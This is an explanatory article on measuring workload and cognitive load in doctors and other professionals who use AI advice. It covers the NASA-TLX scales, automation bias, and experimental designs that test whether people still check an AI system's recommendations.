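# Workload and cognitive load in professionals who use AI advice: measurement, analysis and what the ratings show about oversight

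## What are workload and cognitive load, and why measure them in people who use AI advice?

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity for it. Engineers and applied psychologists developed the idea for machines such as aircraft, whose designers needed to know how much a pilot could handle. Researchers now also measure workload in doctors and other professionals who have to decide whether to act on an AI system's advice.

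A hospital doctor admits a patient and enters eight medicines into a prescribing program, which compares each order with the patient's record and displays an alert when it finds a problem. The program is usually right, but this time it displays no alert for a drug that is dangerous for this patient and warns against another that is safe. A medicines reference one click away would reveal both mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) put medical students in much this position. Whether the doctor opens the reference may depend on how much other work she has, and opening it adds to that work.

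### Demand and capacity

No single definition of workload commands general agreement. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, sorted through 68 of them and found none that the whole field accepts. Most share a core, though: a task makes demands, a person has limited mental resources for meeting them, and workload is how the two compare. Some definitions express the comparison as a difference and others as a ratio. Write *D* for the resources that the task requires at a given moment and *C* for the resources that the person has available at that moment, and the ratio version is

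workload = *D* / *C*

A value above 1 would mean overload, a case that, as Longo and colleagues point out, many of the definitions leave out.

The fraction is a way of thinking rather than a measurement, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. But it explains why the same eight medicines are heavy work for a new graduate and light work for a senior pharmacologist, and why they become heavier for both at the end of a night shift. Longo and colleagues also distinguish a task's complexity, which is a property of the task itself, from its difficulty, which is how hard the person doing it finds it. People's ratings of their own workload (their *perceived workload*) reflect difficulty.

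According to malleable attentional resource theory, which the same survey covers, a person's attentional capacity varies with the demands of the task. This would explain why people perform badly when they have too little to do. If the theory is right, lowering *D* can also lower *C*, so a lighter task is not necessarily safer, which matters for anyone whose job has become monitoring software.

### Load on working memory

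Cognitive load is narrower than workload. It is the share of limited working memory that a task occupies. Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. According to a brief from AHRQ, the United States agency for research on health-care quality, it can hold five to nine pieces of information, of which a person can critically analyse about four at a time. These fade within a minute unless the person tries to retain them. Experience lets people handle more information, because they recall familiar material from long-term memory as a single chunk. For example, a student has to keep "elderly", "failing kidneys" and "on a blood thinner" in mind as separate facts, while an experienced prescriber recognises one kind of patient.

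Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, divides load by its source. *Intrinsic* load comes from the complexity of the task itself and grows with the number of elements that a person must consider together. For example, going from three medicines to eight raises the number of pairs that might interact from three to twenty-eight, and the prescriber must also consider the patient's kidney function. *Extraneous* load comes from poor presentation, such as laboratory results that appear on a different screen from the prescription. AHRQ also counts a chaotic ward and a clinician's worry about a sick relative as extraneous load. *Germane* load is the effort of learning, which builds patterns that make similar cases easier later.

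Germane load has lost support as a separate category. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that Sweller later redefined it as the capacity a person spends on intrinsic load. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), which Sweller co-wrote, lists only intrinsic and extraneous load. Some medical writers still use all three types. *Transforming clinical reasoning* acknowledges the revision but keeps the older scheme because it makes clinicians' learning easier to discuss.

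The distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load is useful for studying AI advice. A program that shows laboratory results on the prescribing screen removes extraneous load, but one that tells the doctor whether the drug is safe takes over part of the intrinsic load, which is the thinking the doctor would have to do to check the advice.

### Two traditions and one questionnaire

Workload researchers study whether an operator can do the job without strain or failure, and they consider physical effort, time pressure and frustration as well as mental effort. Cognitive load research began in the classroom and is about whether a learner's working memory has room left for learning. Darejeh and colleagues similarly describe the workload framework as emphasizing performance efficiency and operator strain, and the cognitive load framework as emphasizing learning outcomes. The two quantities can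 differ, as when a nurse who lifts patients all night has a high workload that puts little demand on working memory.

Studies of AI nevertheless use the terms almost interchangeably, because both ideas start from limited mental resources and researchers in both traditions use the same instruments. The main one is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate their own workload. Gandhi, Classen and colleagues (2023), in *How can artificial intelligence decrease cognitive and work burden*, state that the index "measures cognitive load". *AI as Extraherics* (2024), which concerns AI that prompts its users to think harder, disagrees. It says the index has no accepted connection with cognitive load theory, and recommends a revised version with separate items for the three loads to researchers who want one. Kuo and colleagues observe that papers on workload in human-computer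 interaction often cite cognitive load theory as their foundation anyway. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) repeats an earlier complaint, from Kosch and colleagues, about a "vague understanding" of cognitive workload in the same field.

This confusion matters very little if the question is only whether the work felt hard, but it matters a good deal when someone takes a lower rating as proof that a tool has removed extraneous load. The usual index does not separate the burden of using a bad screen from the burden of thinking about the patient, so a fall in either can lower the score.

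### Checking and deferring

*Checking* means looking for evidence that the advice is right or wrong before acting on it. Many papers call this "verification". The doctor checks when she opens the drug reference. *Deference* means accepting the advice without adequate checking. The doctor defers if she strikes a drug off the list only because an alert appeared, or if she signs the list only because no alert appeared. The second form is easier to overlook because the absence of a warning does not look like advice.

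*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, links it to people's preference for less mental effort, since accepting an output at face value takes less effort than questioning it. Lyell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an *omission error* a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the doctor prescribes the dangerous drug. In a *commission error* a person acts on wrong advice, as when she withholds the safe drug and the patient goes without a medicine he needs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies the same distinction to psychologists, who may adopt a wrong AI suggestion despite the clinical evidence, or fail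 to act because the system did not prompt them.

Deferring to a program is not the same as making an error. When the program is right, a doctor who defers to it and a doctor who checks its advice sign identical prescriptions, so nobody can tell from a run of good results whether anyone checked. Checking also does not guarantee that a doctor will notice wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

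*Oversight quality* is therefore best understood as how well a person rejects wrong advice while keeping right advice. A doctor who overrides every alert never acts on a false one, but she also ignores the correct ones, so she is as useless a safeguard as a doctor who obeys every alert.

### Why ask for a human check at all?

The simplest reason is arithmetical. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program misses one dangerous prescription in ten, the doctor working alone misses four in ten, and their failures are independent. Both then miss the same dangerous prescription in 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%, of cases. If the doctor stops looking and relies on the program, the rate rises to 10%. That is still better than the doctor working alone, so deferring to the program can seem sensible to her, but it is two and a half times the rate when both check. Real failures are rarely independent,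 because a prescription that the program misses may well be hard for the doctor to spot too. Lyell and colleagues similarly warn that decision support can replace the clinician's own search for errors.

There is also a legal reason. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply the systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields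 such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products covered by EU product-safety law.

Taylor Wessing, another law firm, puts the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including clinical decision support, in the product group. The later date would therefore probably apply to the doctor's program, provided the program qualifies as AI and is not just a list of fixed rules. Outside Europe, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

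Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This seems right, and workload is a large part of the context. For example, a doctor who knows all about automation bias may still have only ninety seconds for a prescription.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already gone further and questioned whether people are suited to checking machines. Writing mainly about the operators of industrial plants, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, plus the job of monitoring whether the automation works. People do this monitoring poorly. Even a motivated person cannot attend effectively for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing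 happens. Skills also decay without use, so the operator has to take over in an emergency with less practice than before. Bainbridge also saw a problem in principle with relying on human judgement to check a machine that makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough.

Only some of this applies to advice. The prescribing doctor makes a series of separate decisions rather than monitoring a dial continuously, and she can settle each one in about a minute with the drug reference. But the problem of rare failure still applies. Lyell and colleagues report that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so a more accurate program leaves the doctor less able to catch the mistakes that remain.

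### Why measure workload, and what a low rating can mean

Employers and researchers have reasons to care about workload apart from oversight. AHRQ cites studies that link cognitive overload with task errors and with falling back on default thinking instead of conscious analysis. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a hospital needs to measure workload before it introduces AI and again afterward, because a tool that interrupts clinicians or scatters information can add to the burden it was meant to relieve. Strain may not show in the results, because, as Kuo and colleagues remark, a person may keep the error rate low through excessive effort.

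Workload ratings are harder to interpret when people use AI advice, because a lower rating can mean either that the AI removed needless work or that the person stopped checking its advice. Suppose the doctor rates her workload at 60 out of 100 before the hospital installs the program and at 40 a few months later. The program may now gather the allergies, kidney results and current medicines that she used to look for on four screens, and she may spend part of the time saved looking up the drugs that worry her. Or she may no longer look anything up, because the alerts have been right for weeks and she would rather save the minute it takes. Her rating would be 40 in either case, and her prescriptions might also be the same as long as the program makes no mistakes.

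## How do people rate their workload, and what do the six scales measure?

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, a person who has just finished a task marks six lines, one for each scale, and a researcher turns the marks into a single rating, such as 60 out of 100. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the questionnaire in the 1980s for NASA's Ames Research Center, and the manual that NASA issued with an early computer version describes the full procedure.

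### Six lines and fifteen choices

The six questions, in shortened form, are:

| Scale | What the person rates | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling or other bodily activity it took | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure its pace created | Low | High |
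| Performance | How well she thinks she met the goals, and how satisfied she is with that | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard she had to work, in mind and body, to perform as she did | Low | High |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed she felt, as opposed to secure, relaxed or complacent | Low | High |

Each line has 21 evenly spaced marks, which stand for 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. Only the ends have labels. People usually give their ratings right after the task or a part of it, but they can also do so later while watching a recording. NASA's manual cites two simulation studies, one of helicopter flight, in which these delayed ratings correlated highly with ratings given at the time. This is useful in hospitals, where a doctor can hardly stop to mark six lines after every prescription.

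The performance scale runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so a high number adds to the workload score, as it does on the other five scales. A doctor who is pleased with her prescribing should therefore mark the left side. NASA acknowledges in its instructions to participants that this order has confused some people, and Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the design of the scales, confirmed that it contributes to wrong responses. A doctor who means to mark 25 but marks 75 raises the average of her six ratings by more than eight points.

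After the ratings come the weights. The researcher shows the person every possible pair of scale names, such as effort and mental demand, and she picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. Six scales make 15 pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5, and the score is

weighted score = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which is the *raw TLX*. Suppose that our prescribing doctor gives these answers:

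| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 925 |

Her raw TLX is 300 / 6 = 50, and her weighted score is 925 / 15 = 61.7. Her five ratings other than physical demand average 58, so leaving out physical demand accounts for eight of the 11.7 points between the two scores. Most of the difference therefore doesn't come from her priorities among the mental scales. Low physical demand also keeps raw scores for desk work low. Someone who rates it at 10 cannot score above 85, even if every other rating is at its maximum.

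Reference values help readers judge whether a score such as 50 is high. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the index in human-computer interaction, cites two attempts to supply them. Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers, though the average varied with the field and the setting. Grier collected 1,173 scores, which ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. An idle person does not necessarily score zero, since two of Grier's groups only waited and scored 12.0 and 14.8.

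### How Hart and Staveland arrived at the scales

People mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or effort, so two people may give the same overall rating for different reasons. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, wanted a measure that allowed for these differences without letting them obscure the differences between tasks.

Hart and Staveland began with 19 factors and asked people in a wide range of occupations whether each was equivalent to workload, related to it or unrelated. More than 60% of the respondents considered at least 14 of the factors equivalent to workload, which suggests that people use the word broadly. Several groups then rated their experience on those 14 factors after laboratory tasks and simulated flights. Hart and Staveland used the results to build ten trial scales: overall workload, task difficulty, time pressure,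 own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and the type of activity.

Their main analysis covered 16 experiments, with 247 people and 3,461 sets of ratings. Task difficulty was most closely related to overall workload (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is the maximum), followed by mental effort at 0.73. The correlation for type of activity was only 0.30. People's beliefs about workload did not match their ratings very well. When asked beforehand what mattered, they chose time pressure most often, yet it added little to the prediction of overall workload once the other factors were included. Hart and Staveland suggest this may be because few of the experiments deliberately varied time pressure.

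Nine component scales were too many to use in a simulator or cockpit. According to NASA's manual, some were also irrelevant to workload, such as fatigue, or redundant, such as stress, which overlapped with frustration. The developers combined or revised some scales, deleted others and added two. Three of the final six scales (mental, physical and temporal demand) measure what the task demands of the person, and the other three (performance, effort and frustration) measure how the person and the task interact.

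In the trial version, people set the weights in advance, according to their personal idea of workload. The sources of load in the particular task turned out to matter more than these personal definitions, so in the final version people choose between the scales with a specific task in mind.

The weights may not be worth the trouble. Hart and Staveland found that weighted scores from the trial scales varied between people by about 20% less, on average, than a single overall rating did. A plain average of the scales produced part of that reduction, and they credited the rest to the weights. In a 1991 analysis cited by Babaei and colleagues, Nygren attributed the whole reduction to averaging. Babaei and colleagues add that the range of the weights is arbitrary. If a person chooses consistently, her most important scale always counts for exactly one third of the score, however much it dominated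 the task. They say the raw TLX is the version recommended today.

The developers chose the six scales using tasks such as tracking a target, searching memory and flying a simulator, none of which involved advice. They looked for factors that were associated with feeling loaded, which was a sensible criterion for pilots. They did not choose the scales to show whether a doctor is still checking a program's alerts.

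### What a total hides

Two doctors use the same prescribing program and give these ratings, which I have kept extreme so that the arithmetic is easy to follow:

| Scale | Doctor who checks hard | Doctor who accepts uneasily |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 35 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 35 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 25 | 70 |
| Effort | 75 | 35 |
| Frustration | 25 | 85 |
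| Raw TLX | 45 | 45 |

The doctor who checks looks up every alert she doubts. She finds this hard and somewhat rushed, but she believes she prescribed well and feels calm about it. The doctor who accepts uneasily follows alerts she does not trust. She does little work, suspects she did it badly and feels wretched. Each doctor's six ratings add up to 270, so both have a raw TLX of 45.

Weighting the scales does not always distinguish the two doctors. Suppose each doctor ranks the scales by how much they contributed to her own workload. The doctor who checks ranks them as in the earlier example, with mental demand first and effort next, and her weighted score is 62. The doctor who accepts uneasily puts frustration first, then performance, mental demand, effort, temporal demand and physical demand, and her weighted score is 61. The weights adapt each score to that doctor's own reasons for feeling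 loaded, so two similar scores can hide the different reasons we wanted to see.

Real ratings will seldom diverge this neatly, because the scales tend to rise and fall together. In Hart and Staveland's data, for example, mental effort and frustration correlated at 0.61. But if a researcher reports only the total, readers can't tell whether the ratings diverged.

### What the scales could register when advice needs checking

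Most of the work of checking the AI's advice should show up in the mental demand rating, since that question covers searching, remembering and deciding. But a badly arranged screen can also raise mental demand. Either can raise the effort rating too, because the doctor rates how hard she worked to achieve her level of performance without saying what she worked on. Physical demand will barely change in either case.

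Temporal demand could rise because checking the AI's advice leaves less time for the next patient. It could also rise because the ward gets busier, and a doctor who copes by skipping checks may bring it down again. Her rating at the end of the shift would then reflect the time pressure that remained after she skipped them.

The performance scale needs particular care because it records how well the doctor believes she did. If a false alert persuades her to withhold a safe drug, and she never discovers this commission error, she may rate her performance near the "good" end, which lowers her workload score.

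Frustration may be the most informative of the six scales about unease, and a high rating could reveal a doctor who defers against her better judgement. NASA's manual includes "complacent" among its words for the opposite of frustration, so a doctor who has stopped worrying about the program's mistakes gets a lower workload score. A third doctor, who accepts every alert contentedly, might rate the six scales at 35, 10, 35, 25, 35 and 15, which gives a raw TLX of about 26. A doctor whom the program has really helped could give the same six ratings, so even looking at the scales separately doesn't identify the contented accepter.

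None of the questionnaire's scales measures whether someone checked the AI's advice. To find out whether a doctor opened a drug reference, for example, a researcher has to ask her directly or, better, record what she does.

### Other questionnaires

The simplest alternative is a single question on mental effort, which the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. People answer on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Babaei and colleagues recommend it, along with longer questionnaires from the same tradition, to researchers who mainly want to study cognitive load. A doctor can answer it in seconds after each prescription, so it is easy to repeat. But a doctor who accepts the AI's advice contentedly and one who accepts it uneasily would probably give similar ratings, because neither puts in much mental effort.

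The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), which also comes from aviation, has three scales, for time load, mental effort and psychological stress, each with only three levels. Before the study, participants sort cards showing all 27 combinations of levels from the lightest workload to the heaviest, and the researcher uses their order to work out how much weight to give each level. The sorting is meant to justify combining the scales, whereas users of the NASA-TLX assume that they can combine its scales. It takes a long time, though, and busy professionals are unlikely to welcome it.

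The Physician Task Load, which comes from research on burnout among American doctors, keeps four NASA-TLX items (mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort) and adds them to a total out of 400. Other researchers cut the index to three items, and not always the same three. The choice has large consequences for the two doctors above:

| Measure | Doctor who checks hard | Doctor who accepts uneasily |
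|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX (out of 100) | 45 | 45 |
| Weighted by each doctor's own choices | 62 | 61 |
| Physician Task Load (out of 400) | 220 | 115 |
| Mean of mental demand, temporal demand and effort | 70 | 35 |
| Mean of mental demand, effort and frustration | 58 | 52 |

The Physician Task Load separates the two doctors clearly because it leaves out performance and frustration, the only scales on which the uneasy doctor reports a problem. Without them, she looks less burdened. This may be acceptable in a study of burnout, but in a study of AI advice it would make her deference look like a benefit of the program. With three items, the gap between the doctors is 35 points if the researcher kept temporal demand and seven if the researcher kept frustration instead.

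*Psychological assessment of AI-based decision support systems* (2023) presents an inventory written for AI decision support, covering the system, the task it supports and the job as a whole. The first version had 59 statements on 14 scales, among them usefulness, comprehensibility, time pressure, information overload and job insecurity, plus irritation while using the system. The developers tested it on 223 working people, shortened it, and confirmed the shorter version on another 471. All the participants regularly used decision support at work, but it was not necessarily AI-based.

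In the first sample, statements about the complexity of decisions and statements about information overload loaded on one factor, so people's answers did not distinguish the two. This suggests that a questionnaire may not easily separate the intrinsic load of a decision from the extraneous load around it. The inventory can help explain why a system is burdensome, but it has no scale for checking, and its developers also refer users to existing measures, including the NASA-TLX, for the burden itself.

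### Is the index any good?

Babaei and colleagues first object that the NASA-TLX yields one number, as if all tasks drew on a single pool of attention. Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that seeing, hearing, speaking and handling things draw on partly separate resources. This is why a driver can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones. If the theory is right, two tasks with the same overall score can interfere with a third to very different degrees. Babaei and colleagues also point out that the developers decided in advance to use at most six scales and chose them largely for their correlation with workload, without a theory of what workload consists of.

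Their complaint about how researchers use the index is harder to dismiss. They randomly selected 75 papers that measured workload and were published between 2011 and 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The papers used 22 different terms for what the index measured. Fourteen said they had used the raw version and two said they had used weights, but most did not make clear which they had used. Another 14 had altered the scales, for instance to seven points, and only five mentioned whether people had answered on paper or on a screen. This matters because an earlier experiment by Noyes and Bruneau found that people gave the same task higher ratings on a computer than on paper.

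Babaei and colleagues then tested the index themselves. Ninety-eight people typed sentences with a single key while a program highlighted groups of letters in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second for some participants and half a second for the others. The faster version was harder by the researchers' measure, because people needed 11.81 highlighting steps per character instead of 5.64. Yet the average raw TLX was 52 for the slower version and 48 for the faster one, a difference that could well be chance. The index also correlated only weakly (0.23) with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a newer instrument meant to measure the same thing.

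I would not read much into the lack of a difference. Each participant saw only one version and so had nothing to compare it with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. The hard version also may not have felt much harder. People in the hard condition needed about twice as many steps, but each step took half as long. Putting the averages into the researchers' formula for typing speed gives about two words a minute for both groups.

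Ratings seem more reliable when the same people have tried several versions of a task. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people draft emails, shop on a mock website or question a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did a plain version of the task, a more complex version and a version with needless obstacles. In all three tasks, people rated both harder versions significantly above the plain one. On the website, the average raw TLX was about 20 for the plain version, 26 for the complex version and 33 for the one with obstacles. In *Nasa-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart surveyed 550 studies and also judged the index reliably sensitive to differences that matter in experiments. Hart was defending an index she had developed herself, but Kuo and colleagues were not. Studies of AI advice should therefore have the same doctor rate her work with and without the program wherever possible.

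### Can anyone add the six ratings?

Matthew Bolton, who supervised Taylor's dissertation, and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that adding the scales is not mathematically meaningful, because the ratings only give the order of a person's feelings. A rating of 85 means more frustration than 75, but the step from 75 to 85 may not be as big as the step from 25 to 35. Any other numbers in the same order would therefore represent the ratings equally well, so a conclusion that changes with the numbers depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

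The two doctors who tied at 45 show the difficulty. If the steps near the top of the frustration scale are larger than they look, so that 85 should count as 97, the uneasy doctor's average rises to 47 and she has the heavier workload. If instead 75 should count as 81 on the mental demand and effort scales, the doctor who checks has the heavier workload, with an average of 47 against the uneasy doctor's 45. Both changes are consistent with the doctors' ratings, so we can't use the ratings to choose between them.

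The argument seems correct to me, but it doesn't rule out every comparison of totals. If all six of a doctor's ratings fall after the hospital installs the program, her average falls however the scale points are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. If some ratings rise and others fall, as may well happen when the program saves effort but causes unease, the direction of the change in her average can depend on the numbering. Defenders of the index can also cite Hart and Staveland's experiments, where the weighted scores put the experimental conditions in almost exactly the same order as people's own overall ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.99. That result came from the trial scales and from averages over many people, in which opposite profiles partly cancel out, so it gives weaker support for comparing two individual doctors.

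Unequal steps also affect the analysis of a single scale, which is the reason for the ordinal mixed models that come later.

*Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, warns that researchers follow no common standard for how the scales look or how to round the marks. Taylor found that both choices significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the response format could affect which experimental differences were significant.

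If people can mark anywhere on the line, and their marks fall evenly between the ticks, rounding every mark up to the next tick adds 2.5 points on average, while rounding to the nearest tick doesn't change the average. On a seven-point version, the steps are almost 17 points wide, so our first doctor's 70 for mental demand and 65 for effort would both become 67.

A constant shift does not affect comparisons within one study, but it matters when comparing a hospital's score with the average of 42 from the literature. Taylor also chose a preferred design, partly based on how well its ratings correlated with objective performance. I find that criterion a little odd, since strain does not always show in a person's performance.

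### One number or six?

A total can hide opposite profiles and may not be meaningful when the scales disagree, so it is better to report each scale separately. NASA's manual already presents the separate ratings as a way to diagnose where the load comes from. They are especially useful in studies of AI advice, because a fall in effort with a rise in frustration suggests something different from a fall in both.

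Babaei and colleagues argue that the six scales are factors that correlate with workload rather than dimensions of it, and they criticise papers that compare single scales without computing the overall score. They also found much overlap among the scales. The variance inflation factor, which grows as a scale becomes more predictable from the others, averaged 8.36 for the NASA-TLX scales, against a recommended maximum of 3.3. When they pooled both questionnaires, effort and mental demand were the most redundant scales. Hart saw such overlap as a good sign. Kuo and colleagues quote her as saying that the scales are "all measuring some aspect of the same underlying entity".

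Testing six scales separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If the scales were independent and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The scales overlap, so the actual chance is somewhat lower, but a researcher can still pick out whichever scale happens to favour the tool.

The objections apply more to careless use of the separate scales than to reporting them. It is useful to know whether a program frustrates doctors, even if frustration is not a component of workload. A reasonable practice is to publish all six ratings and name in advance the ones the conclusion will depend on. For a study of checking, I would choose mental demand, effort and frustration, and treat the performance rating as a measure of confidence. In their proposed reporting checklist, Babaei and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers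 decide before the study whether to analyse the total or the separate scales.

### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

All of these methods need people who have done the task. Kuo and colleagues instead had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict the ratings for their three computer tasks. They told the model either to estimate human workload as an AI or to imagine itself as a human. They also either gave it the task materials to read or had it carry out the task, for instance by clicking through the website. The predictions were best when the model imagined itself as a human and carried out the task, and their correlation with the average human ratings reached 0.834 in the chatbot task.

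That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Each correlation pools 54 pairs of averages from all six scales, so the model may score well just by predicting that typing is not physically demanding. The predicted levels were often far off. People rated the plain email task 48 out of 100 on average, and the best version of the model predicted less than 10. Kuo and colleagues corrected much of this error by fitting a line to the human ratings, but they tested the correction on the same ratings they had used to fit it.

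The model's predictions were also wrong about what makes work heavy. On the website, people found needless obstacles worse than added complexity, while the model predicted the reverse. In the email task, people leaned towards complexity as the heavier burden, though not by a clear margin, and the model again predicted the reverse. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same error in the email task. Some participants did share the model's ordering, 16 of the 54 in the email task and 11 of the 54 in the website task. Kuo and colleagues therefore trust such forecasts to compare a design with its earlier version, but not to choose between two different additions to it.

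This limitation is a problem for AI advice because the choice is often between a program that takes over some of the thinking and one that only improves the screen layout. A forecast also depends on what the simulated user does. If the simulated user looks up every drug, the forecast is for the workload of a doctor who checks, but the hospital still does not know whether its own doctors will check.

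## How is a study set up to compare workload with checking?

A low workload rating can mean that the program helped or that the doctor stopped checking its advice. To tell which, a researcher must record the doctor's workload, checking and accuracy together, in an experiment using cases whose right answers the researcher already knows. Each participant gets right advice on some cases, wrong advice on others and no advice on the rest.

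In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, each of the 120 students completed nine patient scenarios, three with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. Every scenario contained one dangerous prescription, and a clinical pharmacist had assessed how much harm it could do. The researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random, so the same patient came with correct alerts for some students and with incorrect alerts or none for others. They also randomised the order of the scenarios, including whether the ones without alerts came first or last.

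A study needs the no-advice condition to show how many errors the program caused. The students missed the dangerous prescription in 78% of the scenarios with incorrect alerts, but they missed it in 49% of the scenarios with no alerts. The incorrect alerts therefore account for about 29 of the 78 percentage points. The no-advice condition is also the baseline for the workload ratings.

A study needs to include both correct and incorrect advice. Deferring to advice that is always right does no harm, so the program will appear to save effort without causing errors. If the advice is always wrong, a doctor who rejects everything looks like a perfect overseer, and the study can't show how much effort good advice would have saved her.

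### Memory, practice and suspicion

A doctor will remember some of a patient's records, so she can't usefully judge the same case three times in an afternoon. Most researchers would give her different cases of similar difficulty and change which cases go with which condition from one doctor to the next, as in the prescribing experiment. They could also have her judge the same cases again after a long gap, but she may still remember the striking ones.

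People also find a task easier with practice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repaired its faults in five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked without help in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, three groups had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and a fourth group continued without one. Workload ratings fell during the middle blocks even in the group without an aid. If all the students had received the aid, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole fall to it.

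Counterbalancing the order, so that half the participants start with the advice and half without it, spreads the effect of practice evenly, but it works less well for suspicion. A doctor who catches the program in a mistake may check it more closely for the rest of the session, whichever condition comes next. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced an aid's failures to raise an alarm during training with people who had only heard that it might fail. The first group made fewer omission errors but just as many commission errors. With only 24 participants, the study is weak evidence that experience makes no difference to commission errors. Still, a study should record when in the session each person first received wrong advice.

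A manipulation can also interfere with the behaviour that the study measures. In some of the prescribing scenarios, the computer interrupted students while they were viewing drug information. Students who never opened any were never interrupted, so Lyell and colleagues had to leave those scenarios out of the comparison. The effect of interruptions on people who don't check therefore remained unknown. Triggering the interruption after a fixed time would have been safer.

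### How often should the advice be wrong?

Good AI programs are seldom wrong in real work, so their errors are hard to study. If the advice is wrong in one case in 100, a doctor has to judge about 1,000 cases to come across ten errors, which would take 50 hours at three minutes a case.

Manzey and colleagues kept the aid's errors rare. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong, and 18 of the 42 people using it accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. This design tests people while they still trust the aid, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per person. The 43% acceptance rate has a margin of error from about 29% to 58%, and one result isn't enough to tell whether a particular participant is a good overseer.

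Lyell and colleagues, by contrast, gave incorrect alerts in half of the scenarios that had alerts, which meant three such scenarios per student. But they had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate", with occasional mistakes, and that they should always double-check. Students who noticed how often the alerts were wrong had reason to become more suspicious than they would be at work. Those who didn't notice were relying on a claim about accuracy that was false in this experiment.

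Whatever researchers tell participants about the program's accuracy can influence how they use its advice. Participants who know that a quarter of the advice is wrong may reject a quarter of it, and those who are told nothing will guess from programs they have used before. A sensible compromise is to tell everyone truthfully that the program makes mistakes, without giving a rate, and to ask at the end how often they thought it was wrong. The researcher can then see whether the people who checked less also noticed fewer errors.

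### Two readers and 40 cases

Suppose two doctors, A and B, each read 40 scans with advice from a program on whether a tumour is present. The advice is right for 30 scans and wrong for ten. Doctor A accepts 29 of the 30 right answers and nine of the ten wrong ones. Doctor B accepts 27 of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects wrong advice is correct. Doctor A is therefore correct on 29 + 1 = 30 scans, or 75%, and doctor B on 27 + 7 = 34, or 85%.

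Reader B seems to be the better reader by ten points. But a quarter of the advice was wrong in this study, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, and each reader accepts right and wrong items at the same rates as before, then

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × (share of right advice accepted) + *w* × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| Share of advice that is wrong | Reader A's accuracy | Reader B's accuracy |
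|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 89.8% |

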